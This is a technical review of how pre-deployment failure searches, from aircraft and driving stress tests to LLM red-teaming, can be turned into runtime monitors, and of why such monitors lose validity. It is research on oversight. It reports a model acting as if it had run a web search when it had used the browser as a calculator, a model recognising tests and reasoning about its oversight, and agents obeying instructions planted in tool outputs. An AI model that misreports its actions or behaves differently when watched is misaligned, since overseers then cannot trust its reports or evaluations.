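# Turning Pre-deployment Failure Searches into Runtime Monitors That Stay Valid

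## Failure searches, runtime monitors and the meaning of validity

Much of the testing that developers do before deploying an AI system is a search for situations in which it fails. They can fix some of the failures they find and use records of the rest to help build a monitor that watches the system in use and raises alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing, because no test campaign covers every scenario and checking therefore has to continue after deployment.

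In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) tested a camera-based controller that taxis a simulated aircraft along a runway. From one starting position, on a clear morning, the aircraft left the runway because the neural network mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline. From the same position at night, the aircraft stayed on the runway because the strip was too dim to mislead the network. From some other positions, the aircraft stays on the runway in the morning but leaves it at night, because the network loses the real centreline in the dark. An engineer who sees the morning failure will want a monitor that raises an alarm in clear morning light.

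A *failure search* is offline testing that looks for situations in which a system fails. The term covers stress testing of vehicles and aircraft as well as red-teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to make a language model behave badly. For physical systems, the search is often an optimisation. Stanford AI Lab describes a version in which an algorithm varies the disturbances a system meets and tries to minimise an objective, such as how far a run stays from violating the specification. A *failure map* stores the results, listing each tested situation with its outcome or a measure of how badly the system behaved. In the runway example, one entry might hold the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day, the cloud cover, and whether the aircraft ended up on the grass.

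A *monitor* is a component that watches a deployed system and scores the risk that it is failing or about to fail. A monitor whose alarm triggers an action is a *guard*. The action might be blocking a chatbot's answer or switching to a *fallback*, a simpler or safer behaviour. Control engineers know this arrangement well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which surrounds a complex, unverified controller with a monitor, a switch and a verified backup controller. A *trust score* is a number that represents how far users should rely on the system in the current situation. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more narrowly, for the agreement between a classifier and a modified nearest-neighbour classifier on the same example.

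### Where a monitor can go wrong

A monitor has five parts, each of which can be wrong on its own: the signal it reads, the labels it was trained on, the scoring rule, the threshold and the response.

A runtime monitor for a neural network always relies on an indirect signal of failure. Ordinary runtime checks can compare a program's state with a rule, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that a camera system in use has no true answer to compare its output with. Possible signals include a second sensor, the laws of physics, consistency from frame to frame, and the network's internal workings. A *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, uses the last of these. The network's own confidence can be a poor signal. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then showed it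 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network named a digit with a stated probability of 0.95 or more, so a monitor that relied on confidence would have accepted those outputs.

A monitor trained on labelled failures learns the definition of failure that the labels use. Chakraborty and colleagues labelled a camera image as a failure if the aircraft would go on to leave the runway from there, whether or not the network had misjudged the aircraft's position in that image. This is sensible because many small misjudgements do no harm. Labels can also be less specific than they seem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors for language-model agents that obey instructions planted in the output of their tools. In one benchmark, 101 of the 2,294 runs labelled "compromised" came from denial-of-service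 attacks, where the label means only that the agent did not finish the user's task. A detector trained on those runs may partly learn to detect unfinished tasks.

The scoring rule turns the signal into a number, and a crude rule can miss abnormal inputs even when the signal is good. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each stay within their usual range while their combination never occurs in normal data. A rule that checks neurons one at a time misses this input, but one that also accounts for how they vary together catches it.

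Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds, by weighing missed failures against false alarms on a sample of past data. A *frozen monitor* is one whose weights and threshold stay unchanged after deployment.

Even a correct alarm is useless if the response comes too late. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception system runs at ten frames a second and stops detecting an object ahead. The car keeps moving until the monitor detects the failure, and if the delay is long enough, full braking no longer prevents the collision.

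### Error rates, and what happens when failures are rare

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. *Recall*, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of failures on which the alarm sounds. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-failures on which it sounds. With TP and FN for the failures that the monitor catches and misses, and FP and TN for the non-failures that it flags and passes,

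$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

The pair of rates at the deployed threshold is the monitor's *operating point*.

Researchers more often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

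Here $S^+$ is the score of a failure and $S^-$ that of a non-failure. A value of 0.5 means chance-level ranking and 1 means perfect ranking.

A high AUROC promises less than one might think. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent for signs that it was about to carry out a planted instruction. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The two numbers are compatible because AUROC averages over all pairs, so a monitor can put the typical failure above the typical non-failure while harmless oddities fill the very top of the list, which is the only part a strict threshold ever reaches. (Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases beforehand and so classes this test as having too little support. It is an existence proof more than an estimate.)

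Neither recall nor the false-positive rate answers the question an operator asks when the alarm goes off, which is whether it is real. Suppose one case in a thousand is a failure, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A million cases contain 1,000 failures, of which the monitor catches 950 and misses 50. They also contain 999,000 non-failures, and 1% of those is 9,990 false alarms. The operator gets 10,940 alarms, and about 9% of them are real. In general, if failures make up a share $\pi$ of cases, the share of alarms that are real, called *precision*, is

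$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Better recall would hardly improve precision. Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 failures, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to nearly 50%.

Test sets tend to hide this because failures are common in them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were under attack, one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set where 144 of 165 runs were failures, but warns that most flags would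 be false in realistic use.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao calculates that if a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a 5% probability, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by defining false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

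### Three questions a monitor can answer

People who build monitors mean different things by "something is wrong". In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three types, which they tried out on an aircraft's landing camera. An *operating-domain* monitor checks whether the system is outside the conditions its designers intended it for. An *out-of-distribution* monitor checks whether the input is unlike the training data. An *out-of-model-scope* monitor looks for signs that the model will be wrong on this input.

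*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars, which shows how the operating domain, the training data and what the model has learned can differ. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside the domain, but the training data barely cover it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data do cover, because the settings that gave the best overall score lowered its accuracy on that sign.

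The term "out of model scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one, the model's scope is the set of inputs where the two agree,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and an ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly outside that set. Much of the field has worked on detecting unusual inputs instead, on the theory that a network does well on what resembles its training data and badly on the rest. Guérin and colleagues show that the theory leaks in both directions. When they brightened ordinary test photographs by a factor of two, an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so an alarm on every brightened picture would have been unnecessary four times out of five. Networks can generalise to inputs they have not seen the like of.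 On the other side, the same classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, and nothing is more familiar to a network than those. The researchers then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that never errs about which dataset an image came from. Even with images of entirely new classes as the unusual inputs, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. With altered or attacked images it did worse.

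The runway failure seems to have occurred in familiar conditions. Clear mornings are common at airports, so an alarm for unusual images would have had no obvious reason to sound. A failure map addresses error directly because each entry records what the system did as well as how unusual the situation was. In the runway case, the map goes further than Guérin and colleagues' definition because it records the outcome for the whole aircraft rather than for one prediction.

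The terms "out-of-model-scope" and "out-of-distribution" do not have settled meanings. Dario and colleagues class any monitor that reads the network's internals or outputs as out-of-model-scope, although much of the literature calls such monitors out-of-distribution detectors. Guérin and colleagues use the two names for two ways of grading the same detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally depends on. This is a different test from whether the output is wrong. For any particular monitor, it is safer to check what its developers graded it against than to rely on the label.

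### What can change after the test

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a successful validation in medicine applies to one place and period, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. The argument applies almost unchanged to runtime monitors. A difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*. Here $x$ denotes a situation and $y$ denotes whether the system fails in it. Four changes threaten a monitor, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) formally defines the three that concern data alone.

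In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of failure in a given situation, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The shift can make a detector less reliable even if it affects only the harmless cases. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

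The failure rate $p(y)$ can change while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of $x$ among failures and among non-failures, stays the same. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change in this case, because each is a rate within one class, but precision does. If failures in the worked example became ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the alarms would correspond to actual failures.

Which situations cause failure can change, so that $p(y \mid x)$ moves while $p(x)$ does not. The usual names are *concept shift* and concept drift. Suppose the airport repaints its side strips. The failure map lists position, heading, time of day and cloud, and every one of those entries still describes a situation that occurs, but the outcomes beside them may now be wrong. (To a monitor that reads the camera image, the same repainting is partly a change in inputs. Which name fits depends on what the map or monitor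 records.)

Last, someone can change the monitored model. Formally, this is another way for $p(y \mid x)$ to change, since a retrained network has a different scope and so, as Guérin and colleagues note, a different ideal monitor. I treat it separately because an update can also spoil the monitor's signal by changing the activations that a probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that the information a probe was trained to detect usually survives an update, but the frozen probe's direction no longer lines up with it.

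A failure map or monitor is *stale* when it no longer describes the deployed system well enough for its purpose. *Revalidation* means retesting a deployed monitor at its operating point after something has changed.

### Ranking and calibration

Revalidation has to establish both ranking and calibration. Ranking means that failures should score higher than non-failures, which is what AUROC measures. Calibration means that stated risks should match observed failure rates, so about 10% of cases with a stated risk of 10% should fail. In a looser sense that is common for alarms, calibration means that a threshold set for 1% false positives should still produce 1%.

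Ranking and calibration can fail independently. Adding 0.1 to every score preserves the order of the cases, so AUROC doesn't change, but every harmless case that scored just below the threshold now triggers the alarm. A monitor that assigns every case the average failure rate is calibrated but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5.

Medicine has long records of the first pattern. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, against an actual 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, against an actual 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also increasingly overstated risk from 2003 to 2012, while their AUROC held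 at about 0.75. Ranking can also fail. A network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52 when researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, pain and similar respects and whose images came from similar scanners under similar orders. Much of its ranking had reflected the hospital's routine. Van Calster and colleagues judge that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking.

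The distinction determines how much work a repair takes. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care records from Silesia, separates "level drift", which a new baseline risk can correct, from "structural drift", where the weights have shifted and the model needs re-estimating. The distinction also determines which check will detect the problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes that flag harmful prompts and then replaced the underlying language models with updated versions. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them, and an existing set of staleness criteria based on AUROC passed all 18.

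## What a failure search records and whether those failures recur in use

A monitor built from a failure map can learn only from situations that the search visited, so the choice of search method limits what the monitor can learn. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out a notation that fits most searches on vehicles, aircraft and robots. The tester varies a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, such as wind gusts, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The simulator turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, and the run counts as a failure if $\mathbf{s}$ violates a safety property $\psi$. For two aircraft, $\psi$ might require that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

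Testers may want any failure at all, the most likely failure, or the probability of failing:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ with } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi, \qquad \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}:\, f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi} p(\mathbf{x}), \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

Here $p(\mathbf{x})$ is a model of how often each sequence of disturbances occurs in the real environment, and the expectation averages over it.

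Random testing would eventually produce all of these, but mature systems fail so rarely that it can take far too long. Most searches therefore minimise a measure of how far a run is from failure. For collisions, this is often the miss distance, the gap between the vehicles at their closest point. A run in which two cars pass half a metre apart then counts as progress, even though they don't collide.

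### Rewarding an adversary for likely failures

Given enough freedom, a search can make almost any vehicle crash. An oncoming car can swerve across at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. They treat the search as a sequential decision process in which an adversary controls the environment. At each time step the adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$, the simulator moves forward and the system under test responds. If the chance of each disturbance depends only on the current state, the probability of the whole path is a product over the steps, and its logarithm is a sum:

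$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Rewarding the adversary with $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step therefore favours ordinary events, while a penalty at the end of the run pushes it towards failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward, which subtracts the miss distance if a run ends without a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also subtracts a fixed penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the adversary's best strategy is to cause the most likely crash available.

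Suppose a simulated pedestrian walks normally at each of ten steps with probability 0.9 and stops suddenly with probability 0.1. A particular crash that needs two stops has a probability of $0.9^8 \times 0.1^2$, or about 0.4%. One that needs four stops has a probability of about 0.005%. The search ranks the first crash higher because it is 81 times as likely.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. Lee and colleagues used a form of tree search, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures with less effort than tree search. For simulators whose internal state is hidden, Lee and colleagues wrote a version in which the adversary controls only the random number generator. They ran the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find likely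 near-collisions in mid-air. They also built a differential version to find situations where a new system fails and an older one does not. Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to planners built on language models.

A failure search produces a set of failure paths, each with its disturbances and its likelihood under the model. The set can be very narrow. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that such methods tend to converge on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored.

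### Finding the boundary between safe and unsafe

Reachability analysis takes a mathematical model of how the system moves and computes which states lead to failure, instead of searching for examples of failure. Chakraborty and colleagues mapped the runway controller's failures this way. The result covers safe states as well as unsafe ones, which is very useful for a monitor.

Methods with formal guarantees are difficult to scale. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) review these methods and find that they handle only certain kinds of neural network. To keep their guarantees, the methods also err on the side of classifying safe states as unsafe, which in the worst case leaves the system with no permitted operating region.

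Sharifi and colleagues designed an evolutionary search called MLCSHE (from "ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope") with runtime monitors in mind. Their example is the object detector in a self-driving car. A detector's mistake is dangerous only in some circumstances. A car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, for example, has done no harm. MLCSHE therefore searches over pairs, each made of a driving scenario and a sequence of detector outputs, and keeps a separate population of candidates for each part. A scenario has seven values for things like weather, time of day and road shape, while the detector outputs cover up to two detected objects with eleven values each. The algorithm combines members of the two populations into pairs, simulates and scores them, and produces the next generation from the best by mixing and random changes.

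The score has to allow for chance, because pedestrians in the simulator move randomly and small changes in input can lead the car's software to behave quite differently. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define the boundary by the share of unsafe cases in a neighbourhood. In their experiments, it lies where that share crosses a threshold $p_{th}$ of 10%. If $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper confidence limits for the unsafe share among the tested points near $x$, the score is

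$$\text{fitness}(x) = \frac{\max\left(|U - p_{th}|,\ |L - p_{th}|\right)}{\max(p_{th},\ 1 - p_{th})},$$

and lower is better. A point scores well if the search has tested enough of its neighbours to be confident that about 10% of them are unsafe.

The test used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. A run was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Sharifi and colleagues limited each method to 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each and repeated every experiment ten times. They counted boundary points that scored below a cut-off and differed enough from one another. With a cut-off of 0.1 and a minimum difference of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, MLCSHE found an average of 57.5 points, compared with 18.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 0.5 for random search.

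At a stricter cut-off of 0.03, the order reverses, with the genetic algorithm finding 3.8 points and MLCSHE none. No method found any at 0.01, because under the formula with 95% confidence limits, that score requires the whole interval to lie within 0.009 of the threshold. This takes more than 4,000 simulations in one neighbourhood, three times the entire budget, whereas a score of 0.1 takes about 40. The score therefore partly measures how heavily the search has sampled a spot, and the genetic algorithm does well at the stricter cut-off because it concentrates its samples in a few spots. MLCSHE's wider spread is probably more useful for a monitor, which has to recognise failures wherever they occur.

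Unusually, MLCSHE generates the detector's outputs itself and never runs a particular detector, so developers can retrain the detector without invalidating the boundary. However, some recorded points involve outputs that no real detector would produce, and the boundary still depends on the rest of the car's software. Sharifi and colleagues did not build a monitor. About fifty points are very few for a 29-dimensional space, so it is unclear how well a monitor would work between them.

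### Why the record is a biased sample

These methods produce quite different data for a monitor. A list of failures contains many examples of failure and few or none of ordinary operation. The share of failures in the list depends on how intensively the search targeted them, so it can't be used as a failure rate. A boundary provides cases from both sides, close to where they are hardest to tell apart, but it doesn't show how often the system will come near that boundary.

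An operator needs an estimate of failure probability to work out how many alarms will be real. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making this estimate the goal from the start, because computing it also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. The estimate's weak point is $p(\mathbf{x})$, the likelihood of encountering conditions $\mathbf{x}$ in use, because someone has to know, for example, how often pedestrians hesitate in the middle of the road. Statisticians can correct for a search that oversampled failures only if they know how the search chose its tests.

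A second bias comes from the choice of parameters. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. The walking speed was always one metre per second, so the tests don't cover a pedestrian who runs. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Fremont and colleagues drew the values evenly from ranges they chose, so the 2% is not an estimate for real roads.

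The cost function can also keep failures out of the record. Corso and colleagues mention a driving search that penalises disturbances which break a set of rules, so that the adversary's cars obey traffic law. This makes the failures more useful to engineers, who can't do much about reckless drivers, but it leaves the map with few entries for those drivers. A monitor that treats "no recorded failure" as "safe" will therefore rarely raise an alarm around them.

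The evidence that a region with no recorded failures is safe depends on how the search sampled it. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If they all pass, one can be 95% confident that $p$ is below roughly $3/n$, or 0.23% for 1,300 tests. This bound doesn't apply to an optimiser's tests, because they are not independent random draws. The region may have no recorded failures because it is safe, or because the optimiser found a better score elsewhere early on and never returned. Inferring a region's safety from neighbouring results is also risky, since Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between their three parameters and collisions. They did configure their software to store the safe runs, each with its margin of safety, which at least makes it possible to distinguish regions that were tested and found safe from those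 that were never tested.

### Whether simulated failures happen on real vehicles

All of this assumes that the simulator is accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. The simulator can be easier than reality and miss real failures, which gives false confidence, or it can have flaws that cause false alarms, which are failures that never happen on the road. Both errors put wrong labels in the failure map. A monitor trained on false alarms learns to detect simulator defects, and one trained on labels that miss real failures learns to classify dangerous situations as harmless.

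Fremont and colleagues made an early direct comparison between simulation and track tests. They ran seven of their simulated tests at a test track in California, using a Lincoln sedan with the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. In eight runs of the two tests that had failed in simulation, the car was unsafe five times and hit the dummy once. In fifteen runs of tests that were safe or marginally safe in simulation, the car was safe fourteen times.

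The simulation was therefore informative, since 63% of runs were unsafe in one group and 7% in the other. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for five unsafe runs out of eight is about 24% to 91%. In one test that simulation had rated marginally safe, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on its first run. Five runs of another test gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But even when Fremont and colleagues repeated one simulation five times with identical settings, the car took somewhat different paths. An entry in a failure map is therefore better stored as a failure frequency over several runs than as a single "safe" or "unsafe".

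A year later, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran far more tests by using a 1:16 scale car that keeps to its lane by camera, along with a simulated copy of the car and its track. They disturbed the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes of brightness, at five strengths and with three neural networks. In 58% of these 285 combinations, the outcome was equally severe on the physical car and in simulation. It was worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

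Cases that pass in simulation carry the greatest risk of false confidence. Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 of them, and 25 failed on the real car. In 21 of those, the car left the track and did not recover. By contrast, the effects of adversarial images, which an attacker computes to mislead the network, were never worse on the real car and were worse in simulation 44% of the time. Real camera noise may disrupt the attack. Part of the mismatch may come from the training rather than the simulator, because each network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones.

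In the same study, Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated runs by randomly switching off parts of it and seeing how much its steering varied. Of the 86 simulated passes, 25 later failed on the real car, and 21 of those had uncertainty above the median, as did 21 of the 61 that didn't fail. A map that stores a signal like this next to each outcome can mark the passes that deserve less trust.

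More recent measurements on a single track found more failures in simulation than in reality in some scenarios, and fewer in others. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small vehicle. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They compared pure simulation with the real car and with mixed reality, in which the real car drives on real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows failed runs in the scenarios where simulation and reality disagreed.

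| System and scenario | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A network that failed in simulation drove perfectly well in reality, while a modular system that passed in simulation failed half of its real runs. The network also passed in simulation in a room where it always failed in reality. Because the errors ran in both directions, no single correction factor could repair the failure map. Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's mismatch to the simulator's sensor data, which were too clean. When they bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which showed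 that the simulator had modelled the driving well enough.

Industry engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly judge a simulator's fidelity relative to its purpose, so a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception. This matters for monitors because many read camera images or a network's response to those images, which simulators reproduce least faithfully.

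Track tests and mixed reality are slow, so *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) suggests checking simulated failures against existing recordings. An engineer describes the failure scenario in a formal language, for example "a pedestrian in an intersection, facing the car". An algorithm then finds every labelled real image that fits, and the engineer runs the perception system on those images to see whether it still fails. On 700 street images and five scenarios, the algorithm found every image that three human searchers had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of these were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were false matches caused by labelling errors, such as a pedestrian on the pavement labelled as being in the intersection.

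Kim and colleagues tested only the matching and did not count how many simulated failures persisted on real images. Their method handles single moments, not sequences. One of the five scenarios, a car cutting in from the right, had no match in the data. Missing matches are likely to be common, since the failures that most need checking are often rare.

The wider literature doesn't settle how many of the failures in a typical failure map would also happen in the real world. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 76% of them deal with reducing it. Only 61 measure more than one kind of discrepancy, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour, and even those don't establish which discrepancies change whether a test passes or fails.

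### Language models in tests and in real conversations

A red-team prompt is run on the real model, so errors in simulated physics can't affect the result. The result may still differ from what happens in use, because test prompts are unlike ordinary traffic and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of both effects on its own models.

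Tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Often the format, such as exam-style questions, gave the test away. The model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as scheming, compared with 0.12% of samples from real traffic. These figures don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, but they suggest that a probe trained on failures from tests and harmless cases from real traffic could score well by detecting tests rather than failures.

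To get closer to real use, Williams and colleagues replay real conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rate in the replayed conversations as their forecast of the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

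The comparison most relevant to failure maps is between replay and Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The set is in effect a list of found failures. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Results on the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replay was right 92% of the time on the same categories. A collection of past failures can be excellent material for training a guard but nearly useless for forecasting how often the guard will need to catch such failures.

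Replay is less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and better than assuming that rates would not change in 11 of 20. But it did not beat that assumption on the overall score chosen in advance. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

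An error of that size would badly mislead anyone planning a monitor. If the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the forecast implies that about one alarm in 620 will be real, whereas the actual rate implies about one in 31.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live product, a problem similar to the one with simulators in driving. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents make this harder because their behaviour depends on files, websites and services that the replay has to imitate. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools. A judge model then saw a real and an imitated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids,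 and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the imitator had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to roughly rank failures by how common they are. Both sets of forecasts describe chat better than other uses, since the private data excluded business and developer traffic and any conversation with an attached file.

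Replay also can't replace red-teaming for the rarest harms. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. An adversarial search might find it in an afternoon but wouldn't show how rare it is.

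## Looking up the current situation in a stored failure map

The most direct way to reuse a failure map is to keep it and consult it while the system runs. The monitor finds the stored situation most like the current one and reads off what the system did there. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners*, tried this on language models that drive a simulated car. (The lead author is a different Chakraborty from the one who tested the runway controller.)

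### Stress-testing a language-model driver

At each time step, the language model receives a written description of its own car and the five nearest vehicles, and it picks one of five actions: carry on, speed up, slow down, or move one lane left or right. The adversary edits this prompt, whereas in most adaptive stress tests it controls the other road users. It can imitate a failed sensor by deleting any of the position, velocity, acceleration or lane details, or it can add noise to the numbers. It can also shuffle the order of the details, remove the worked examples of past decisions, and ask for a cautious or a faster driving style.

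Style, noise, shuffling and examples each have two options. Each of the four sensor details can be included or left out, but at least one must be included. This gives $2^4(2^4 - 1) = 240$ possible prompt settings for each traffic scenario.

Chakraborty and colleagues sample five answers from the model at each setting and score them with an undesirability function $U$, for which they try three definitions. Let $N = 5$ be the number of answers, $C_a$ the number that chose action $a$, and $R(a_i)$ the simulator's reward for the $i$-th answer. The three functions are normalised entropy, action diversity and negative reward:

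$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{a} \frac{C_a}{N}\log\frac{C_a}{N}, \qquad D = \eta \prod_{a}\left(1 - \frac{C_a}{N}\right), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(a_i).$$

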